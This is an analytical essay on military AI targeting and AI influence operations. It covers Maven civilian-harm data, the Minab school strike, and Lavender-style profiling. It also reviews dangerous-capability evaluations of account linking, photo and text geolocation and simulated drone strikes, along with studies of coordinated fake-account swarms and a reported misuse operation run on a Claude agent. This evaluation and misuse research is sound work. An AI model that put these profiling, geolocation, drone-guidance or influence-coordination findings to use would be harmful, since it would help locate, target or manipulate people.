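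In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi compared civilian harm in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He used records from Airwars, a civilian-harm monitor that has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

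| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small (about 9 such strikes before and somewhat over 30 after), so the increase could be due to chance.

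Even a clear increase in civilian deaths would not show that Maven caused it. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without AI. Maven may still have contributed by helping to find more targets, one of its goals, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

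*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version that The Intercept published, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is narrower and better supported than the causal claim the headline suggests. It is a fair reply to those who promote military AI as a way to spare civilians, such as Palantir, which told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Properly testing whether Maven increased or reduced civilian harm would require comparing strikes with and without it under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records to do that.

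The journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that Maven's first models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

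A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful death. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating the people in it as a threat.

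The US military has occasionally confirmed Maven's involvement in strikes. In February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The casualty does not establish that the software misidentified anything, since a strike on a correctly identified military site can also kill people nearby.

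Lavender is a more direct test of profiling than any of these cases. A model can recognise lorries from the air without data about their drivers, so a company that profiles voters would have little to contribute to building one.

### The Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

Maven had grown into a much broader product by the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings together drone, satellite, radar and text data and helps staff build target lists. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the system helped identify targets for the campaign, and that officials added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the campaign began.

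The main attraction is speed. According to Vision of Humanity, 20 soldiers using the system in a military exercise handled a targeting workload that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If those 20 soldiers shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said that AI had cut work that used to take "hours and sometimes days" to seconds. He was describing the pace of staff work, which can increase without a matching increase in strikes. But when staff can propose targets that fast, verifying them requires faster work or more people.

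On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Other counts range from 156 (Amnesty International) to at least 175 (early reporting by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A preliminary American assessment, described in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*, also found that the United States was probably responsible but had not meant to hit a school.

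The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall separated the two by 2016. Just Security, citing multiple news outlets, says the preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. If so, the record had been wrong for about a decade.

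The evidence about AI is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays their account that the military's records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. On this account, the software repeated a human record-keeping error and gave it more authority, but did not misidentify the school through its own analysis or order the strike. A better system might have noticed the wall in recent satellite images, so there is still a case for calling the recommendation a software failure.

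People also had several chances to catch the mistake. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025.

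Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that targeters often work with outdated imagery, and that the first image and intelligence they receive on a target are "just the start" of their work. He called the strike a failure of basic targeting doctrine. The Israeli military invokes the same standard for its own analysts. In both cases, the defence of the software depends on checks that insiders say were rushed or skipped.

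An official account could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes that AI helped with the targeting and that a person made the final decision, but even if he is right, that would not explain why the person approved the strike.

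Nobody has reported that the strike on the school in Minab involved profiling people, although it is sometimes cited as proof that AI can't be trusted to profile people for attack. The known error was a failure to check whether an old record about a building was still true. Even a perfect test of who belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would have left the school on the target list.

### From choosing an audience to choosing a target

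Lavender is therefore the closest case to how influence operators and advertisers rank people. This kind of inference becomes less reliable when it is used to choose people to kill, although it then has to meet a much higher standard.

Advertisers usually have better training labels than intelligence agencies. A shop can train a model on thousands of confirmed buyers. An intelligence agency often has only suspicions about who belongs to an armed group, and its definition of membership may be very broad. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It warns that if similar definitions shaped Lavender's training data, the tool could mark civilians for attack. A model trained on such labels might reproduce them almost perfectly and still be wrong about who is a fighter, and a test that used the same labels would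 not reveal the problem.

Advertisers also find out quickly when they are wrong, because people ignore the advert. After a strike, the best witness to a mistake may be dead, and the military that made it usually controls the investigation. The military may take years to admit the error, if it ever does. If analysts count a dead man as a militant because the software had flagged him, the mistake becomes training data for the software. Influence operators often get poor feedback too, but they can run an experiment on a new audience the next day, which no armed force can ethically do with strikes.

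Members of an armed group have strong reasons to hide. Suppose half of the members in the worked example stop using phones, so the classifier catches 9,000 members instead of 18,000. It still flags the same 49,000 non-members, and precision falls from 27 to about 16 per cent. Developers can respond by treating evasive behaviour as suspicious, as Sariel's remarks about changing phones suggest, but refugees and people with broken phones behave the same way. Most voters and shoppers don't try to mislead the people profiling them, and when some use false names or block tracking, the advertiser loses only a sale.

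A profile is precise enough to act on when the expected gain from being right exceeds the expected loss from being wrong, so the more harm a false positive does, the more precise the profile must be. If an advert costs a penny to show and a successful one earns a pound, it is worth showing to anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of buying, and a list with 27 per cent precision is excellent. A commander who judged the harm of killing a civilian to be nine times the benefit of killing a militant would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that a target was a militant, and more than 99 per cent sure if the harm were 99 times the benefit. Many people would reject any such ratio, and the laws of war instead require attackers to verify their targets and to presume that people are civilians.

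A profiling system built for persuasion could still help an armed force decide whom to investigate. Being 13 times better than chance greatly reduces the searching, and a wrong guess does little harm if analysts discard it before anyone acts on it. The Malaysian platform's methods for sorting voters might be useful at that stage. To choose whom to strike, the force would also need reliable evidence of who the fighters are, independent sources to confirm each name, and a current location, none of which the platform's operators needed to post propaganda.

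## Are AI models that find people well also good at guiding weapons?

The best public evidence on whether the same AI models are good at both finding people and attacking them comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from tests of how well models link accounts, sort people into categories, work out locations from photographs and text, and write flight software for simulated attack drones. The models that were better at locating people were mostly better at guiding drones too. But the comparison covers only five models, and the correlation is about as strong as is usual between two unrelated AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), so it is weak evidence that skill at finding people helps a model guide a weapon.

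Four of the five models are Anthropic's own: Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores are more useful for comparing these models than for judging what AI can do today.

### Linking accounts and sorting people

For the "find" step, Anthropic had AI models write WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts by fictional people, set around protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It made 200 tasks from these posts, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The model being tested had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into those with useful information, their close associates, and those who did not matter to the investigation.

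Anthropic scored both tasks by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of the true links (or members of a category) that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier in the earlier worked example, with a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent, would have an F1 of about 0.41 out of 1. F1 is a reasonable way to compare models, but it treats a false link and a missed link as equally bad, and they would not be equally bad for someone choosing whom to strike.

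Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3 did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, where the data were noisier and the fictional people were more careful. The scores for sorting people were closer together. Mythos Preview again came first, Sonnet 5 came last, and Kimi K3 scored about the same as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

The models were also fast. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in about 11 minutes, which supports Anthropic's argument that analysis is getting cheaper.

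The invented posts had repetitive, unnatural phrasing, and Anthropic uses the scores to compare models, not to predict how well they would do on real data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence from real accounts. It found that language models could link pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real identities at scale, and did so better than older methods. The experiments used only publicly available models, so the skill is not confined to the strongest systems.

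### Locating people from photographs and posts

For the "fix" step, Anthropic gave the models 6,000 Flickr photographs from across the continents and hid the location data. The models had no search tools. Anthropic had already removed pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups and drawings, so the test was easier than one using a random sample of someone's photographs.

Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km. Anthropic compared this with results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a street scene is. The median error was 151 km for the best players, in the top 0.01 per cent, and 1,714 km for players in the much weaker Gold Division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at placing outdoor photographs. The comparison is loose because the players saw different pictures, mostly of roads, and could look and move around the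 scene. Memorised photographs probably don't explain the models' scores, since the results were similar for pictures from after the models' training data ended.

There is also independent evidence that general-purpose models are good at locating photographs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that specialised location systems often do well on benchmarks partly because they recognise the photographer. In four of the five benchmarks they checked, between 56 and 98 per cent of the test images came from people whose other pictures were in the systems' reference data. When the researchers removed this overlap from a street-view benchmark, the share of images for which PLONK, the top-ranked specialised system, named the right country fell from 73 to 47 per cent. Two general-purpose models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, rose to first and second place, and they did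 the same on a benchmark of Flickr photographs. A general-purpose model can therefore be among the best at locating photographs, although its developer may still have trained it on some location tasks.

For text, Anthropic used a 2010 collection of Twitter posts. The models read one week of posts from each of 1,697 users, whose names Anthropic had hidden, and tried to work out where each user lived. They could search the web, with restrictions to stop them from looking up the answers. The median error ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. Anthropic also gave the models the pseudonyms of 185 users without their posts. No model did better than the New York guess, which suggests that the models had not memorised the collection.

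Anthropic also tested GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, bringing the total to six. At least one of the six reliably placed 135 of the users, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Most of those people had named a specific place, such as a street or campus building. Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 to luck. The models often tried to work out who a user was, but this didn't always help. In one case, both Mythos models tried it, and their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the person's home.

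| Model | Median error, photographs (km) | Photographs placed within 1 km | Median error, text (km) | Simulated drone strikes that hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7% | 20.1 | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1% | 20.9 | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0% | 21.7 | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7% | 26.4 | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9% | 31.3 | 0.7% |

Anthropic notes that these tests resemble picking out people in large cities for further monitoring and don't cover pinpointing someone in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield.

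### Guiding simulated drones

In the drone tests, the models wrote flight software for a small simulated quadcopter and used the results of each flight to revise the code before the next. The main test covers the final stretch of an attack. Each launch began 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that Anthropic had already marked in the first camera frame, and the software had to fly the drone into it. Each model was tested in nine settings, with five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial, for a total of 540 launches.

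Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of launches, Mythos Preview on 70 per cent and Mythos 5 on 53 per cent, but Kimi K3 did so on only 15 per cent and Sonnet 5 on 5 per cent. When the vehicle moved at road speed, Opus 5 fell to 47 per cent and the two Mythos models to 20 and 17 per cent, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 almost never hit it. When the vehicle was dull-coloured, only Opus 5 hit it at all, on 8 per cent of launches. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around them.

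The 540 launches are weaker evidence than 540 independent attempts would be, because launches in the same trial used successive versions of one program. Each model made only 45 separate attempts at the problem. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits came from the easiest setting, so its overall hit rate of 1.6 per cent mostly reflects how many hard settings Anthropic included.

The gaps between models were smaller in a second test, which involved dropping a weight on a target. With a stationary target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 landed nearly every drop within five metres, while Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 succeeded on 92 per cent of flights and Kimi K3 on 83 per cent. With a slowly moving target, the two Mythos models and Opus 5 succeeded on between 69 and 77 per cent of flights and Kimi K3 on 53 per cent, while Sonnet 5 missed most of the time. In the hardest setting, with gusting wind, Opus 5 succeeded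 on 28 per cent of flights and no other model succeeded on more than 7 per cent.

The third test covered navigation when GPS was missing or false. With a clean signal, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically finished 15 to 20 metres from the destination and the Mythos models just under 30 metres, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 finished more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

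The tests all ran in simulation, with simpler graphics than real camera images, and success doesn't guarantee that the software would work on real hardware. But the models worked alone and without internet access. Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound, because a person could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes.

The best text result in the location tests has a typical error of 20 km from someone's home, while the guidance test starts less than half a kilometre from a vehicle that someone else has already found and marked. A model could come first in both and still be unable to locate a target precisely enough for guidance to start.

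### How much five models can show

The simplest way to compare the two skills is to rank the models on each. From best to worst at locating people from text, the order is Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3, Sonnet 5. By strike rate, it is Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Kimi K3, Sonnet 5. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then:

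rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Opus 5 moves by two places between the rankings and the Mythos models by one each, so the sum of *d*² is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. If the two skills were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur about 12 per cent of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders of five models agree with the first ranking at least this well. Four of the models also come from one developer and probably share much of their training, so these five provide less evidence than five unrelated models would.

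The result also depends on the choice of test. The correlation with strike rate is 0.6 when median error is measured on photographs instead of text, because Sonnet 5 beats Kimi K3 by one kilometre. The photograph and text rankings have a correlation of 0.9. This is consistent with the location tests having more in common with each other than with drone guidance, though five models are too few to establish that either.

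Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the three stronger models and the two weaker ones. Among the stronger three, Opus 5 was the best at guidance but the worst at location. Its median error on photographs was almost five times Mythos Preview's, yet it hit the vehicle about one and a half times as often. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead on photographs to better vision and knowledge of the world, whereas the drone tests depend on writing and improving software. The important division may therefore be between knowledge and engineering. If so, an ordinary coding benchmark would predict guidance skill better than a profiling test would.

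Kimi K3 is near the frontier at linking accounts on easier tasks but hits almost nothing with a drone. This is weaker evidence that skill doesn't carry over than it appears, because part of the gap comes from comparing easy tests, on which most models do well, with a hard one, on which most fail. Kimi K3 falls behind on the hard linking tasks, and it does fairly well at dropping a weight on a moving target.

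Across the five models, text-location errors differ by a factor of about 1.6 and strike rates by a factor of nearly 30. These figures don't show that guidance skill varies 20 times as much as location skill, because a kilometre of error and a percentage point of hits have no common unit. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in ability, or the reverse.

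### One general ability or many

A stronger argument for carry-over doesn't depend on these five models. If a single general ability drives most benchmark scores, a model that is better at almost anything, including persuasion, will tend to be better at targeting too.

There is a lot of evidence that AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores move together. The largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 per cent of all the variation among 156 models on ten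 benchmarks. The two results are not independent, because both analyses used scores from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected their own data on 65 models. From a model's answers to only 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This would be impossible if every task needed a separate skill. However, their method assumed several abilities, and it predicted better than a version that assumed only one. Their main analysis also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

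The general factor partly reflects progress over time. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent, although the sample was too small to be sure that the drop was real. A single number still captures most of the differences between models, but it misses some real ones. Zhu found that a model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation in a set of work-related benchmarks that he held back, and that using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. The extra factors helped only with the type of statistical model that fitted best.

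The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, still had one dominant factor.

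Even a strong general factor wouldn't explain why the scores move together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers work on many separate abilities because their customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller pattern, in which Claude models stood apart from the rest by being better at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

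In a deep world, any developer who builds a better general model also builds one that is better at targeting, even without intending to. In a contingent world, skills that few customers ask for would lag behind, but drone guidance would probably still improve because it uses the same kind of programming as ordinary robotics, which is in demand.

Evidence from hacking, another dangerous skill, fits a mixture of the two. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) says that the model's hacking skill probably came from its general capabilities, since Anthropic did not optimise it for hacking. But in *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness at hacking partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. If both are right, a dangerous skill can appear without anyone aiming for it, but a developer can still limit it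 to some extent.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between pairs of benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Some of those pairs had only a handful of models in common, and a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. Even so, because of the general factor, 0.7 is about what one would expect from two tests with no special connection. A correlation of 0.7 between finding people and guiding weapons across 50 models would rule out chance, but it would not show that the two skills share anything beyond general ability. To show that, the two scores would have to agree more closely than each model's overall ability predicts.

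### Finding and following a person indoors

The benchmark Drone-Bench combines finding and physical control in one task. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, describe it as a test of whether a model can program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. It is a surveillance task with no weapon. Andon Labs ran it on 15 models from three developers, without giving Anthropic access to the benchmark, and divided the job into five sub-tasks:

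- Reconstruct: turn video of the office into a three-dimensional model and a map of obstacles.
- Localize: work out where the drone is on the map.
- Navigate: fly from one room to another.
- Detect: recognise the person from a reference photograph.
- Follow: keep the person in view as they move.

To pass a sub-task, a model has to match software that Andon's staff wrote with the help of coding agents. Newer models did better on all five sub-tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, beat the staff's software on every sub-task except Reconstruct, where the best score was about 47 per cent of the passing standard. On a real drone, it detected and followed a person better than the staff's software did. But it couldn't get from room to room, because errors in its map carried over into later steps, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

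Drone-Bench shows how uneven a model's ability can be even within one small job. Fable 5 was better than the human-AI team at recognising and tracking a person, the steps that most resemble targeting, but it failed at making a map. Because the full task needs every step, the mapping failure decided the result. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect success at the full task to come suddenly once a model can reconstruct a room. That seems plausible for the office they used, but they tested only one floor plan, with slow drones and few people, and never outdoors or in a crowd.

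The models were also inconsistent. In ten runs of each sub-task, Fable 5's best run met the standard on four of the five, but its average run did so on only three. Across all the models, average performance trailed the best run by about six months. The best run matters to someone who can test ten programs and keep the best one, while the average matters to someone who relies on an unsupervised agent to get it right the first time. Errors also compound when one targeting tool feeds another. If five independent steps each worked 90 per cent of the time, all five would succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

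Other drone tests give mixed evidence on how closely flying skill follows general ability. Holder's DroneBench, a different benchmark despite the name, has four tasks in building control software. Models have improved steadily, and recent ones succeed at more than half of it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* had models steer a simulated drone directly instead of writing software. Small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required format or to stop when they should. A model that is weak overall can therefore be good at one part of flying, particularly when the test doesn't depend on programming.

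### No test of persuasion

None of these tests measures persuasion. Anthropic's evaluations begin with finding people and end with simulated weapons, and Drone-Bench covers surveillance. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers models' willingness to identify targets but not their accuracy. The task closest to influence work is sorting people into categories, but Anthropic's categories reflect a person's value to an investigation, whereas an influence operator would want to know what the person believes and what might change their mind.

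Even if persuasion correlates with profiling, and profiling correlates with guiding weapons, persuasion may not correlate with guiding weapons. Suppose both correlations were 0.7, which is generous for the first given how little personal data added in the persuasion experiments. The correlation between persuasion and guidance could then be anything from about zero to 1. Measuring it requires giving the same models both a persuasion test and a guidance test.

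## Does the coordination of many AI agents carry over?

There is no good public evidence that a team or program that can coordinate a network of fake accounts well can also coordinate a swarm of attack drones. Both consist of many members pursuing one goal, and both can use ordinary agent software, meaning programs that give several language models their own roles, memory and tools and pass messages between them. But that software supplies nearly everything a network of fake accounts needs and much less of what a drone swarm needs.

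### What each group has to coordinate

Each fake account needs a stable identity, a record of what it has already said, a job and a posting schedule, and its story has to fit with those of the other accounts. Drones need some version of all this, but they also need to know where the other drones are, avoid collisions, react within a fraction of a second, and carry on when the enemy shoots one down or jams the radio. A strike cell (the staff and software that plan and run an attack) has similar problems when it puts several aircraft into the same airspace and has to keep them apart, which armed forces call "deconfliction".

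The last column of the table is a judgement based on the systems described below.

| Need | Network of fake accounts | Group of drones | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Instructions, past posts, notes on contacts | Current positions, a map, the state of the task | Agent software for text; specialised software for live positions |
| Roles | Writing, replying, amplifying, managing | Scouting, relaying, attacking | Mostly agent software |
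| Timing | Minutes or hours | Fractions of a second | Agent software for posts; control software for flight |
| Consistency | Stories that don't contradict each other | Agreement on which drone does what | Agent software for stories; planning algorithms for drones |
| Position and spacing | Not needed | Essential | Specific to the physical task |
| Lost members and links | Open a new account | Continue at once without the missing drone | Specific to the physical task |

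Needs that share a name can differ a lot between influence operations and drone swarms. Shared memory for fake accounts can be a text file last updated yesterday, while a drone's record of its neighbours' positions is out of date within seconds. Timing differs too. A good influence network has to coordinate without appearing to, which doesn't help keep drones from colliding. Accounts that act in perfect unison reveal that they are connected. Anthropic found signs of coordination in one network of about 70 fake news sites when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes.

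Large language models are also too slow to fly drones directly. In *SkySim* (2026), a system for controlling simulated drones with plain-language commands, the language model took 34 to 50 seconds on average to produce a plan, depending on the number of drones. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover at least half a kilometre in that time. A safety filter therefore runs locally, 20 times a second, without waiting for the model. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) used language models to rebuild Boids, a program in which simulated birds flock by following simple rules. The rebuilt version needed about 300 times as much computing time as the original.

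Engineers can get round this by limiting what the language model does. The system in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) uses its language model only to turn spoken orders into structured data. Conventional algorithms then divide up the tasks and carry them out. A more ambitious approach is to train a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movement, but a review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), found that nobody had demonstrated such a model controlling several drones on physical hardware.

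Drones also need special training to cope with lost radio links. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026), drones learned a reconnaissance task together, and each learned to infer the information in messages it didn't receive. They coordinated nearly as well as if every link had worked. Ordinary agent software can restart a chatbot that stops responding, but restarting doesn't help a drone decide where to fly while it is cut off.

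Language models are more useful for planning a mission, though they have been unreliable at that too. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo et al., 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could run groups of drones in a flight simulator. The missions were civilian, such as covering an area, holding a formation and irrigating crops. The models struggled even with simple missions until the researchers added planning tools and automatic checks. Newer models would probably do better, but better reasoning alone would not remove the delay.

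Skill at coordinating agents could more plausibly carry over to a strike cell's office work. Agent Network, the US system that scans intelligence and gives commanders options, mostly handles data and documents. A team that has organised agents to monitor social media and draft posts would find some of that work familiar.

### Simulated influence campaigns

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

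- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across platforms.

None of this coordination involves physical space. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms could escape the limits of human-run influence operations. As an example of those limits, they cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They present the harm from AI swarms as conditional. Most of the experimental evidence on how such agents coordinate comes from simulations in which the audience is also AI.

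*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to the other 40, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against. The researchers tried three settings and ran each three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a shared strategy.

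| | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Group deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Most of the mutual support appeared in the first setting. The agents did not know who their teammates were, but 82 per cent of their re-shares went to teammates, probably because posts that promoted the same candidate were easy to recognise. If the agents had re-shared posts at random, and everyone had posted equally often, the figure would have been about 18 per cent.

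Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as deliberating with them. This may overstate the effect of the knowledge alone. They write that the agents received no explicit guidelines on coordination, but their appendix says the teammate prompt adds "explicit instructions for coordination", which could account for some of the gain. A platform could also find the campaign agents by how similar their posts were. On a similarity scale where identical posts score 1, their posts averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users.

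Coordinated accounts may also be influential because of their reach. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested this by holding reach constant. Groups of 12 AI users saw the same number of hostile posts, either from one account or from four accounts making the same argument in different words. With the four main models, four accounts moved opinions 0.057 points more than one account did, on a scale from −3 to 3. With three larger models, four accounts moved opinions 0.040 points less. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The four accounts wrote independently, so this tested only a simple kind of coordination. People may also be more impressed than AI users by an apparent consensus.

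*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these simulations. A manager agent read summaries of the campaign and sent private guidance to 1,000 operator agents, who posted to 10,000 simulated civilians. The campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on the simulator's own scale, compared with matched runs that had no operators. A second campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

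The comparison runs contained no hostile accounts, so these figures combine the effect of coordination with the effect of 1,000 extra accounts. An AI judge and a preset formula also determined how much each post changed a civilian's beliefs. Olejnik and colleagues say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The software did work at scale, including in one run with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians.

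### The shared Iranian agent and the Russian drone swarm

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a real attempt at each kind of coordination. The operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian opposition group, ran on a shared AI agent platform that used Claude. Each workspace had its own memory files of approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts. One operator loaded the movement's founding doctrine into the agent's memory for the others to reuse. The agent could keep producing content without someone directing every session, but people remained in charge, with a committee approving material and editors sending corrections to managers.

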